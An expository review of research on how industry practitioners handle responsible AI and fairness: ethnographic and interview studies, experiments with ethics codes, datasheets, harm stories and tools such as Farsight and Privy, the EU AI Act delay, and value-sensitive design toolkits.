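Practitioners in the toolkit sessions had an hour or two set aside for fairness, without the clients, deadlines and managers they deal with at work. Many of their employers have publicly committed to responsible AI, but an outsider cannot tell whether those commitments affect how people build the systems. A few researchers have tried to find out by observing practitioners at work or interviewing them in confidence.

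### Templates completed for clients

In 2023 Nadia Nahar and colleagues studied a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI). They reported the fieldwork in September 2025 in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. The organisation's governance team already wrote responsible AI templates and trained other employees to use them, and the researchers expected to help improve this material. Between April and November they observed three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a member of the governance team and a data scientist. They also interviewed five employees and talked informally with two developers. In all, they observed for about 22 hours and took more than 50 pages of notes.

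The governance team broke the work into steps, coached data scientists, monitored their progress and brought in outside help, including the researchers. Yet in the project meetings the team was invited to, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One data scientist filling in a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and concentrated on tracing data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Another team completed them retrospectively, and only to show clients that it had complied.

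Those clients received a finished assessment, but the team had written it too late to affect the work it described. Anyone judging by the paperwork would have counted this team as a success and the data scientist with the half-empty template as a failure, although neither had used the template to think about fairness.

After several project meetings, Nahar and colleagues asked one data scientist directly about possible concerns. The data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage has led practitioners to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so people whose projects involve neither stop looking and may miss a risk to privacy or safety. A data scientist with a client waiting also has a practical reason to deny any concerns.

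The study covers a single organisation, although the researchers had heard similar stories from colleagues elsewhere. They were not allowed to record, so their account relies on notes taken at the time. They also saw only meetings and working sessions, and people may have discussed fairness informally or considered it alone. In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML*, Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024) interviewed 22 technical practitioners in ten countries in mid-2023 and found that they made judgements about how to turn values into technical steps but did not document them systematically. Practitioners may therefore think about fairness without mentioning it in meetings, although colleagues then cannot dispute their judgements.

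Even 22 hours of observation is valuable in a field that relies heavily on interviews. If the researchers had spoken only to the governance team, they would have heard about templates, training and coaching, all of which existed. They concluded that the data scientists lacked motivation more than guidance, and then tested whether fictional stories of harm could motivate them.

### Which groups a team chooses to test

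A team that looks for unfairness still has to decide whose treatment to examine. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, studied how 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies would make this choice. They interviewed a product manager from each team and then held two 90-minute workshops with each of the seven teams that continued. In the workshops, each team planned a test to measure its system's performance separately for different groups of people. The researchers encouraged the teams to carry on during the two to six weeks between workshops, but none had discussed the subject again when they came back.

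Every team listed more affected people than one test could cover, and deciding whom to put first caused more argument than any other part of the workshops. Participants considered how badly a failure would hurt each group, but many had to guess, because their teams normally heard only from customers and users. They also considered how easily they could collect data or fix a problem, how much bad publicity a failure might attract, and which customers and markets the company valued most.

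Each of these criteria can give a vulnerable group lower priority. One participant recalled that problems with British English were attractive to work on because they were quick to fix, though speakers of British English are unlikely to get especially bad service. Prioritising by publicity favours people who can make a complaint spread on social media. One applied scientist suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users in the group, which favours large groups even though it sounds even-handed.

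Suppose a team ranks the harms of a predictive text system by multiplying each harm's severity by the number of people affected. In this invented example, the system irritates a million users by suggesting American spellings, which the team scores as 1, and sometimes suggests insulting phrases to 40,000 speakers of a minority dialect, which the team scores as 10. The spellings total 1,000,000 and the insults 400,000, so the spellings come first. The insults would come first only if the team rated an insult as more than 25 times worse than an unwanted spelling. Someone on the team could defend a rating that high, or could argue that no number of minor irritations should outrank an insult. By multiplying, the team can rank the harms without ever discussing this disagreement.

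Market priorities affect design even earlier. Participants on almost every team said their companies ranked languages or regions in tiers and launched in the most valuable ones first. One product manager's team started with English in the United States and Canada and worked down the tiers, mostly according to business opportunity. The manager pointed out that if speakers of a third-tier language got a useful feature two years later, they would fall further behind people who already had an advantage. The team could test its system carefully in every market without ever discussing the order in which it served them.

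In a team working on fraud detection, interests clashed openly. The part of the business responsible for catching fraud wanted the strictest possible model, while the commercial side did not want to label so many clients as fraudsters. A team member said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team "gave in to the commercial point of view", and its manager said the customer defined the best metric. The customers were the companies running money-transfer platforms, and the people whose transfers the model might wrongly flag took no part in the discussion.

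These teams reasoned explicitly about values when given three hours and a set of questions. Several participants described the conflicts clearly and objected to their own companies' priorities, but they had neither the power to change those priorities nor a budget for finding out whom their systems harmed. Several teams said managers wanted evidence of unfairness before they would pay for a test, even though testing was the only way to get that evidence.

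Madaio and colleagues drew their workshop participants from a narrow group. Six of the seven teams worked on language technology, and the researchers recruited partly through message boards about fairness, so the participants probably cared more about fairness than most practitioners. The workshops ended with plans for tests, but the researchers did not follow the teams to see whether they ran the tests or changed a product as a result.

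### What it costs to raise a concern

Interviews from 2019 to 2023 suggest that companies ignored fairness work more often than they rewarded or punished it. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven of them did this work on top of their official jobs. Many volunteers struggled to describe it in their performance reviews, which had no place for it. In several organisations, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were already on their way to release.

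Most of these organisations acted under outside pressure, usually from bad press or the law. Some employees used this to their advantage by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to an American investigative news organisation. Asking this may well have got problems fixed, but it led colleagues to consider the company's reputation rather than the people at risk. It would give them no reason to address a serious harm that no reporter would ever discover.

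By 2022, more companies had people whose official job was responsible AI. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom held or had held such jobs, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and online events. Colleagues were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff generally had no authority to require changes and depended on persuasion. Product managers controlled the time and money. One interviewee recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

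Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what happens in it "decoupling". A company may have a policy that nobody follows, as with the skipped template sections in the 2023 fieldwork. Or employees may follow a policy faithfully, but it does little to achieve its stated purpose. Ali and colleagues expected this second kind to be common in AI ethics, because the results are hard to measure and ethics is not the company's main business.

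An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to prove that the platform would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. That proof amounted to predicting the future, and the intern never saw anyone produce it. Meanwhile, the company kept pursuing engagement by default, without anyone arguing that it was worth the harm.

Reorganisations were a less obvious problem, as the same intern's team had three bosses in three months and no one could tell the intern which projects others had already tried. Ethics staff who rely on personal relationships to get things done lose much of their influence when reorganisations move their colleagues. A checklist attached to a fixed review might survive a reorganisation better than an informal understanding with a sympathetic manager.

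One director at a large technology company had never consulted its fairness team and denied ever noticing a fairness problem near or after a launch. The director said the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised the company, including the director's part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. One interview can't show how common this attitude is, but it does show how a manager can sincerely report no problems when no one has given them a reason to look.

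Practitioners who look for ethical problems take a personal risk. Participants in the 2020 checklist study described pressure to work fast and fears for their careers. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees started a company's AI ethics work, then left after realising that he might one day have to blow the whistle without protection. Others said that the pressure was greatest on employees from marginalised groups, who often cared most about the work and felt obliged to speak up.

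Some ethics staff found ways around their lack of authority. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, found similar tactics among 23 practitioners from 17 companies. The practitioners attached fairness questions to compulsory privacy assessments or expressed fairness in the numbers engineers already used, but worried that such tactics would compromise their aims in the long run.

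If a speech system mishears people with a certain accent, the team can accurately describe the fix as "a better product" and may make it without ever discussing fairness. The affected callers still benefit. But that description helps little when the right decision is to leave something out. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a case in which the answer to an ethical problem was not to use AI for the feature at all, which is hard to present as an improvement to a product whose selling point is its AI.

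Interviewees also reported that advice worked better early, while a team was still deciding what to make and the advice could influence the project's direction. Teams often asked for it after training the model, when changing course meant missing a deadline. This matches what practitioners wanted from a staged checklist, but it is again the advisers' own account of when their advice succeeded.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The sample may overrepresent people with a grievance, or it may leave out those with the worst experiences, who have the most to lose by talking.

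### What 161 studies report

Much of this evidence predates the spread of generative AI, and companies may have improved since. A review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026, gives the fullest account of the trend. They began with 45 studies they already knew, searched four computing databases and several from other disciplines, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies with evidence from industry practitioners, which excluded papers that proposed or tested a tool without such evidence. The search ended in August 2025 with 161 studies. Two of the nine authors annotated every study, and all nine discussed how to group the findings.

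The review gives good reason to think that awareness has grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until researchers asked about it. More recent participants, including those with no special responsibility for the subject, could usually explain why it mattered. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Differences between samples cannot explain this result, although the first interview may have made the practitioners notice the subject more.

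Specialist jobs have also become more common. Early studies described developers finding bias by accident or discussing it in casual conversation. Studies since 2023 describe companies that employ responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts, and some that regularly test for fairness. For some practitioners, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets. Participants in the early studies had often never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them, while many recent participants already used such tools and adapted them to their own work.

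Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. These studies, from the earliest to those of 2025, describe shortages of staff, time and money. Specialist teams are still small, and practitioners often do fairness work on schedules that product teams have set for other purposes. The problem is worst at startups, because even founders who want to test for bias may be struggling to keep the company in business.

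More than 100 studies found that the available tools and guidelines were too abstract to apply to real projects. In 2024, a survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies still struggled with published guidelines, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. The studies also support the finding from reviews of published tools that few help with early choices, such as what problem to solve, so a team can have more tools than it had in 2020 and still lack one for the decision it faces.

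These totals measure how often researchers reported a problem, not how many companies have it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn whether a manager allowed time for a fairness test, but a much weaker way to learn whether the test changed the product, because the practitioner may not know what would have happened without it.

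Some of the apparent progress may reflect whom researchers could interview. Once companies create specialist jobs, researchers can recruit the people who hold them, and those people are bound to know more and use more tools than the average developer. In the 2023 fieldwork, specialists worked in the same organisation as data scientists who ignored them, so an interviewer there could have found evidence of either great progress or none, depending on whom they interviewed.

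All nine reviewers have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and they read the 2024 checklist interviews more optimistically than the evidence allowed. Their main conclusion, however, is that practitioners may recognise responsible AI values without giving them priority in daily work. They also note that most of the studies concern predictive or traditional systems, and call for research on generative AI inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Findings about a team predicting loan defaults in 2021 may not apply to one releasing a new language model today.

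### Poor tools, or too little time and authority

Two things could explain the gap between what practitioners know and what they do. The tools may be poor and need to be replaced with better ones. Or practitioners may lack the time to use them, the authority to act on the results and any reward for trying. If so, they won't read a better checklist either.

Counting complaints cannot separate the effects of low priority from those of abstract tools. Of the 161 studies, more than 120 reported that ethics had low priority and more than 100 reported abstract tools, so at least 60 reported both. The two problems also make each other worse. Turning a vague guideline into a test takes hours that a busy team does not have, and a person with no time will find almost any guideline too vague.

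More useful evidence comes from cases where either the support or the incentive changed while the other stayed the same. Nahar and colleagues observed an organisation that gave data scientists step-by-step instructions and personal coaching, which should have made up for much of what a template lacked. Most still did the minimum. One team completed the same templates once it wanted to show them to clients. The incentive made the difference, at least to whether the team filled in the forms, but this compares only a few people in one workplace.

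By contrast, Madaio and colleagues ran workshops that gave teams protected time and guidance to plan fairness tests. Participants argued seriously about whom their systems might harm. But most teams had no standard metric that suited their product, and many lacked data on the groups they wanted to compare or knowledge of the languages involved. The extra time helped teams notice these shortages but not fix them. Time also seems to have been insufficient in the toolkit sessions, where volunteers with an hour to spend on fairness still copied a metric from the example code.

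Authority matters most after a tool has helped someone find a problem. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so it would include an auditor who had only one suggestion out of 50 rejected. Still, these auditors had found something they thought worth changing, and a better tool would not have given them the power to change it.

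The evidence therefore somewhat favors the explanation that teams lack time, authority and reward, because these seem to determine whether a team opens a tool and whether anyone acts on the findings. The tool's quality and the user's skill affect what the team learns from using it. Neither explanation quite fits the data scientist who saw no concerns to begin with and so would not have benefited from more time.

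A company could test this directly. In a hypothetical trial, it would randomly assign 40 teams to four groups of ten. The first group would carry on as before, the second would get a better checklist, the third would get two days for fairness work and the right to delay a launch, and the fourth would get the checklist, the time and the authority. Outsiders would then count the teams in each group that made a substantial change to reduce a harm before launch. If the counts were one, two, three and seven, the better checklist would have added one team without the extra time and authority, and four teams with them. Counts of one, six, two and six would instead suggest that the old checklist had been the main problem. A real trial would need larger groups to rule out luck, but even a modest one would be more informative than another round of interviews about obstacles.

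### Regulation as a motive

Law can give practitioners some of the leverage they lack, because a manager will find a legal duty harder to ignore than a colleague's worry about fairness. Interviewees in 2019 named legal compliance as a reason for their organisations to act, and Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in later studies cited current and expected rules to win their managers' support. In four surveys that asked practitioners to rank responsible AI concerns, privacy always came first, which may reflect how long companies have had to obey privacy law. Practitioners in several European countries also said they had learned about these issues through the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Most of this evidence is about awareness and budgets, and little of it is about whether products changed.

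The largest test will be the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and introduces its duties in stages. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those Euronews (2025) lists for analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Leaseurope, a European leasing industry body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. At the end of 2026, a company selling CV-screening software is therefore preparing for these duties but does not yet have to meet them.

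Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers delayed the legal requirements so that companies would first have standards and guidelines for turning them into concrete workflows. Lawmakers had run into the same difficulty as toolkit makers: people could agree on a requirement without knowing how to put it into practice.

The amendments may also remove a practical obstacle to testing for bias. A product manager in Madaio and colleagues' 2022 study of test planning said that privacy rules left the team with no approved way to collect the personal data it needed to compare groups. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new law extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases. A team that could not legally check how its system treated disabled applicants may now be able to, though it will still need a budget and applicants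 who are willing to disclose whether they have a disability.

It is too early to say how the delay has affected companies. Deng and colleagues argue that the prospect of regulation alone leads companies to write policies and hire specialists. If so, a postponement of 16 months or more could take pressure off managers who acted only because of the deadline. It could equally give others time to prepare properly instead of filling in forms at the last minute. The studies in the review date from before the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, so they cannot show which effect the delay has had.

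The bigger worry is that the duties will produce more box-ticking once they apply. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance", meaning that a company adopts the required committees and documents but works much as before. They point to the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by creating personnel procedures. Courts came to treat the procedures as evidence of good faith, even where the employers' practices had not changed. Studies of AI in finance, healthcare and recruitment, where such laws already apply, similarly found that organisations made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it.

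However, Rakova and colleagues describe research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that ambiguity in privacy rules gave companies' own privacy professionals more power, because their employers needed someone to interpret the rules. Those professionals could then push for more than the legal minimum. The lending interviews described earlier showed both patterns. Some lenders searched hard for fairer models, while others only tried to look good to the examiner. The outcome probably depends largely on whether the person interpreting the law can change a product or only write about it.

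Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators rely less on exhaustive reporting and fixed templates, and instead ask companies to justify their trade-offs, record why they chose a remedy and show what they did about each risk they found. This comes close to requiring explicit reasoning about values. A company could still invent the reasoning afterwards, but that is harder if an inspector compares dated drafts with the date of the decision. The team that completed its templates for clients would have failed that check even if its answers were good.

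## Controlled experiments on codes, documentation and examples of harm

Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned working teams to use an ethics tool or go without one. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on individuals, most of which lasted an hour or two. These experiments leave out deadlines and managers. But because the researchers assigned the material at random, a difference between the groups reflects either the material or chance, not the kind of person who chooses to use it.

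### A code of ethics and 11 dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it affects such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told 29 students and 49 professionals that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the company had strong ethical standards.

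Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, mostly based on developers' questions in an online forum, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma was whether to take work data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the answers, among students or professionals, even when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the page containing the code.

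The experiment measured what participants said they would do, and it could have detected only a large effect. If half the professionals without the code would choose a given action, the code would have had to change that share by about 27 percentage points for groups of this size to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. Correcting for 11 tests makes the required change larger still. The largest gap among professionals was on a dilemma about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code chose one action, compared with 50% of those without it. A real effect of 21 points would matter a great deal, but one gap of that size in 11 dilemmas could well be due to chance. Other dilemmas left little room for improvement. In one, 59 of the 63 students said they would stay late at the office.

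Having participants read a code is also a poor way to test a checklist. A team using the 2020 fairness checklist looks for problems in its own product and works out what to do about them, whereas in this experiment the researchers had already found the problem and supplied the options. The control group had also just heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. The result is more worrying for companies that publish principles and expect their staff to apply them, or that use checklists with items as general as those in a code.

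One dilemma resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software kept diesel cars' emissions within legal limits only during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to build software that evades a test. The other students were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious cases might work better than a code. However, the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Those who knew about it may have already cared more about ethics, and they also knew how badly it had turned out for Volkswagen.

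### A datasheet for photographs of faces

A datasheet is more specific than a code of ethics because it describes one dataset. Boyd's 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems. The datasheet experiment was published as a journal article in 2021.

The 23 participants, including eight students, planned a system for a fictional jewellery chain that wanted its cameras to recognise repeat thieves and spot suspicious behaviour. They all received a description of the job and 171 photographs of faces. Boyd judged that 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed white people. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants chosen at random. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes, then answered increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

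Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue before the questions began, compared with four of the 12 without. If the datasheet had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. An effect is more plausible because four of the seven raised their first issue while looking at the datasheet, one of them after reading which photo-sharing website the pictures came from. But the datasheet stated that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the people in them might not have consented, so Boyd was partly testing whether engineers would read it, and ten of the 11 did so without encouragement.

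Everyone without a datasheet mentioned at least one issue by the end of the interview. They apparently knew enough to see a problem but had not brought it up while planning, perhaps because they didn't consider it part of the task. A well-timed question might therefore have much of the same effect as a datasheet. Boyd warns that if the question is asked at every meeting, people could start answering "no" out of habit, which is roughly how the data scientist in the 2023 fieldwork answered.

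The experiment is evidence about awareness rather than action, because participants made too few unprompted decisions for Boyd to compare how the groups would have acted. All four people who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet, but this is only suggestive. Participants who noticed a problem did not always think of a sensible remedy. One engineer without a datasheet planned to make up for the shortage of dark-skinned faces by darkening photographs of light-skinned people. Another, who had a datasheet, thought of the same thing but rejected it because facial features differ as well as skin tone.

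Two participants disagreed more deeply about false alarms. One feared that a wrongly accused shopper could be hurt when the police came, and asked whether that was "worth saving 500 dollars for a stolen ring". The other, who had read the datasheet, preferred extra false alarms because missing a thief would cost the shop more. They disagreed about how much an innocent shopper's safety was worth, which a fuller description of the photographs would not have settled.

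### Stories about the practitioner's own system

After their 2023 fieldwork, Nahar and colleagues tested in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* whether stories of harm could engage non-champions, practitioners with no particular motivation or duty to promote responsible AI. They suspected that news coverage had led such people to dismiss the subject. This seems to contradict the Dieselgate finding, but that scandal closely matched the dilemma the students faced, while a data scientist who works on lift maintenance may see no connection between that work and a biased hiring system.

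The researchers therefore had a language model write stories of harm about each participant's own system, in several steps designed to make them concrete, severe and surprising. In one sample story, a maintenance system keeps delaying repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it. For comparison, the model wrote ordinary stories of the same length from a single simple instruction.

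To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, the researchers advertised their study as being about how people evaluate machine learning. They analysed the sessions of 29 practitioners, five of whom were champions. Each participant looked for harms in their own project using two fairness sections of a Microsoft impact assessment form. They did the first section without stories and the second with either two ordinary stories or two vivid ones, assigned at random. The published averages imply that 13 people saw ordinary stories and 16 saw vivid ones.

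With ordinary stories, the average time spent rose from 7.5 minutes on the first section to 8.3 on the second. With vivid stories, it rose from 5.4 to 16.6. The paper's introduction describes this as ten times more time, which can only refer to the increases, because people with vivid stories spent twice as long on the second section as people with ordinary ones. The two groups differed somewhat on the first section, but the effect remained large after the researchers adjusted for that and for participants' experience and attitudes.

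Participants spent some of the extra time reading, so it does not necessarily reflect better thinking. One participant read five stories and spent 31 minutes on the section. The range of harms is more informative. On average, vivid stories led participants to name 1.38 kinds of harm that they had not named in the first section, compared with 0.31 for ordinary stories. Both differences were statistically significant. The change was modest in absolute terms, with people who had vivid stories listing an average of 2.31 harms, up from 1.31.

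The recordings also contain some evidence of explicit reasoning. Two researchers coded the transcripts for signs of reflection and found that only participants with vivid stories challenged their own assumptions or considered several points of view. One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that the field's societal harms were very low and recorded none in the first section. After reading the stories, the participant called one very implausible but accepted that a model could favour code written by English speakers. By contrast, a participant with ordinary stories asked whether they could "just copy and paste" one into the form.

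The researchers had a language model judge a separate set of 240 stories. It rated 89% of the vivid stories as relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones, but rated the vivid ones as surprising more than twice as often. Selecting stories for surprise and severity may get people's attention but direct it to dramatic harms. A team that had just read about a trapped employee might not give enough weight to the gap between the two groups in the hospital example, because that gap would make a dull story.

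Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants what they had done since, and nine replied. The six who had seen vivid stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking data labels more strictly and rewriting a product's terms and conditions. The three who had seen ordinary stories reported vague plans or no change, although one had shared what they learned with their company's responsible AI team. These replies are encouraging, but people who had changed something had more reason to reply, and nobody checked whether the respondents had made the changes or would have made them anyway.

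### Suggestions while writing a prompt

Farsight adds examples of harm to the software people use to write prompts for a language model. It shows a warning symbol, news reports about similar systems, and possible uses and harms suggested by a language model. The full version, unlike the simpler Farsight Lite, also lets people explore and edit these suggestions in a branching diagram.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested both versions of the tool with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms an email summariser might cause. They then examined a system for detecting toxic text in three groups of 14, which used Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide that combined a Microsoft exercise with a list of harm types. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without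 help, which shows what they could do once the suggestions were gone.

On that task, Farsight users named an average of 2.42 more harms than they had at the start, Farsight Lite users named 3.00 more, and users of the guide named 0.14 fewer. The researchers tested whether each group had changed, not whether the changes differed between groups, but the gap is wide. They suggest that the guide may have been tiring, since three of its users did noticeably worse afterwards.

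The written guide still affected how people thought. Before using a tool, most participants began by considering how the software could fail. After using any of the three, more of them began by considering who would use the system and for what. One participant described a shift from "protecting the AI company" to thinking about the people who use its product.

Seven experienced raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the added harms to be no more likely or severe on average. But the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, so their scores could easily have missed a real change in quality. For example, three raters scored the likelihood of a bad summary damaging a journalist's reputation as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

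This is good evidence of increased awareness within a single session, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the increase lasted. Farsight gave no advice on preventing the harms. Some participants volunteered their own ideas, such as a right of appeal for people whose posts the system removed, and one said they would reconsider whether to continue with the feature. Others felt anxious about harms they could do nothing about. One warned that people have an "empathy quota", so a tool that points out harms without offering remedies might displace more useful work.

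### When the model fills in the answers

Tools like Farsight can help practitioners think of harms they would have missed, or do that thinking for them. Counting the harms on a finished form does not show which happened. While participants were using Farsight, for example, their lists included any of the model's suggestions that they agreed with and would report to colleagues. Only the final task, which they did unaided, could show that they had learned something.

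*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a tool for assessing the privacy risks of a planned AI product. Both versions guided users from possible uses to risks and then to remedies. Twelve practitioners without privacy expertise worked from a plain template, and another 12 could ask a language model for suggestions at each step. Thirteen privacy experts judged both groups' assessments to be high quality. They rated the risks in the model-assisted assessments as more relevant, more severe and more clearly explained, and the remedies as more effective.

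A better assessment may protect users regardless of who thought of its contents, but the experts' ratings cannot show how much of the thinking was the practitioner's. This matters if a team later changes its product, because someone has to recognise that an old remedy no longer works, and a person who merely accepted the model's suggestion may not know why the remedy was there. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that automation can reduce critical engagement and weaken skills, especially among junior staff. Both of their groups used a version of the tool, so the comparison measures what the model added to a structured form, not what the form itself achieved.

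How much thinking a team still does depends on how much of the process is automated. In their 2024 work on an impact assessment template, Bogucka and colleagues describe a proposed system that collects information from people involved with a project, uses language models to find further risks and benefits, and fills in the report for experts to review. They also found that working through a template helped people "think differently" about AI. A team that receives a completed report may lose that benefit, as may a team that receives a checklist already tailored for it.

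The model's training data also influences what a team considers. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) found that a small model trained on harms reported in the news could produce suggestions similar in quality to a larger model's. Models have improved greatly since then, but one trained on news coverage may still favour harms that reporters find interesting.

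Requiring more effort from practitioners might help, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues argue that the full Farsight worked better because people could edit and extend its suggestions, and say it outperformed the simpler Farsight Lite on every measure. Yet people who had used Farsight Lite improved slightly more on the unaided task. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, a language model wrote both sets of stories, and people tried to copy only the ordinary ones. Practitioners may do more of the thinking themselves when they have to turn a surprising example into a specific harm than when they get a list of plausible answers.

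A stronger test would measure the quality of the assessments separately from what participants had learned. Researchers could ask participants a week later to assess a related product without the tool. If the group that had used the tool wrote better assessments at first but did no better on the later test, the tool would have improved the assessments more than the participants' reasoning.

### What engineers built

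One earlier experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), did measure the systems that people produced. About 400 machine learning engineers built algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information on a job application. Roughly 80% were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and most of the others were more experienced freelancers. The researchers ran the algorithms on 20,000 people whose real test scores they knew. They also changed the recorded gender of some candidates, and nothing else, to see whether the predictions changed.

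They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data that underrepresented some kinds of people, and the second received data without this flaw. The third received the flawed data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short plain-language paper on how to correct for the flaw.

The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. Suppose an algorithm underrates women by five points on average, with individual errors varying widely. An engineer who reduces that variation makes the algorithm more accurate, but it still underrates women by five points on average. The reminder seems to have led to more careful work without correcting the bias it was about.

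Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of this benefit arose because engineers with good data worked harder and responded more to incentives. Using a tool to persuade a manager to pay for better data may therefore achieve more than using one to warn the engineer about bad data.

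Cowgill and colleagues come closer than the other experimenters to testing design decisions, because an algorithm reflects the choices its maker actually made. But no employer used these algorithms, and the engineers could not refuse the project, consult applicants or delay a launch. The study's result is a reason not to assume that a practitioner who has a problem in mind will build something fairer.

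The experiments by Boyd, Nahar and Wang make it likely that specific material about practitioners' own data or products can help them notice a wider range of issues, at least for an hour. None of the experiments followed a product to launch, and the only reports of changes to real projects come from the few replies to Nahar and colleagues' follow-up survey. A company that adopts such a tool can reasonably expect its staff to raise more issues, but it has little evidence that the tool will change the system it releases.

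## Design studies of cards, maps and games for weighing values

Most of the tools in those experiments helped people notice more harms. A team still has to decide which harms to accept and who will bear them. Several researchers have built cards, maps and games to make people argue about that choice. Most of the evidence about these tools comes from design studies, in which researchers build a tool, watch people try it and revise it.

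### Value sensitive design and the Envisioning Cards

Many of these tools draw on value sensitive design, a method for considering human values throughout technology design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s. Designers work out whom a technology will affect and which values are at stake (the conceptual investigation), study how those people experience it (the empirical investigation), and examine how its features support or undermine those values (the technical investigation). Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, describe the process as "top-down", moving from the ethical effects that designers intend to the technical specifications that should produce them.

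The Envisioning Cards, which Friedman and David Hendry presented in 2012, help with the conceptual part. Their prompts cover stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology is used everywhere). The hospital team in the earlier example might use a card about time to consider whether doctors will still be good at spotting patients after relying on the system for five years. The team would only be guessing at the answer until it did the empirical part, which takes much longer than a card exercise.

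### A toolkit for setting values against each other

In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach for designers deciding what an AI product should be. They make three criticisms of existing toolkits. Most are PDFs, websites or workshop materials, so designers have to leave the software they work in to use them. Most are also meant for evaluating a design late in a project, when changes are expensive. Finally, their clear instructions and fixed order of steps discourage designers from exploring conflicts that have no simple answer.

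Studies of companies and reviews of published tools support the first two criticisms. The third is more debatable because practitioners in many studies complained that guidelines were too abstract, and a deliberately ambiguous tool could make that problem worse.

The toolkit has three parts. A library describes eight things AI can do, such as detect, forecast and generate, with two examples of each. The second part is a set of 24 "value-harm cards", each with a definition, examples and questions. Fourteen are for values a design should promote, and ten are for values it should protect. The researchers seem to use "harm card" to mean one of these ten. It names something to protect, such as human oversight, and the designer works out what harm would follow from neglecting it. The third part is a map with two blank axes. The designer puts a card on each axis and places product ideas in the space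 between them.

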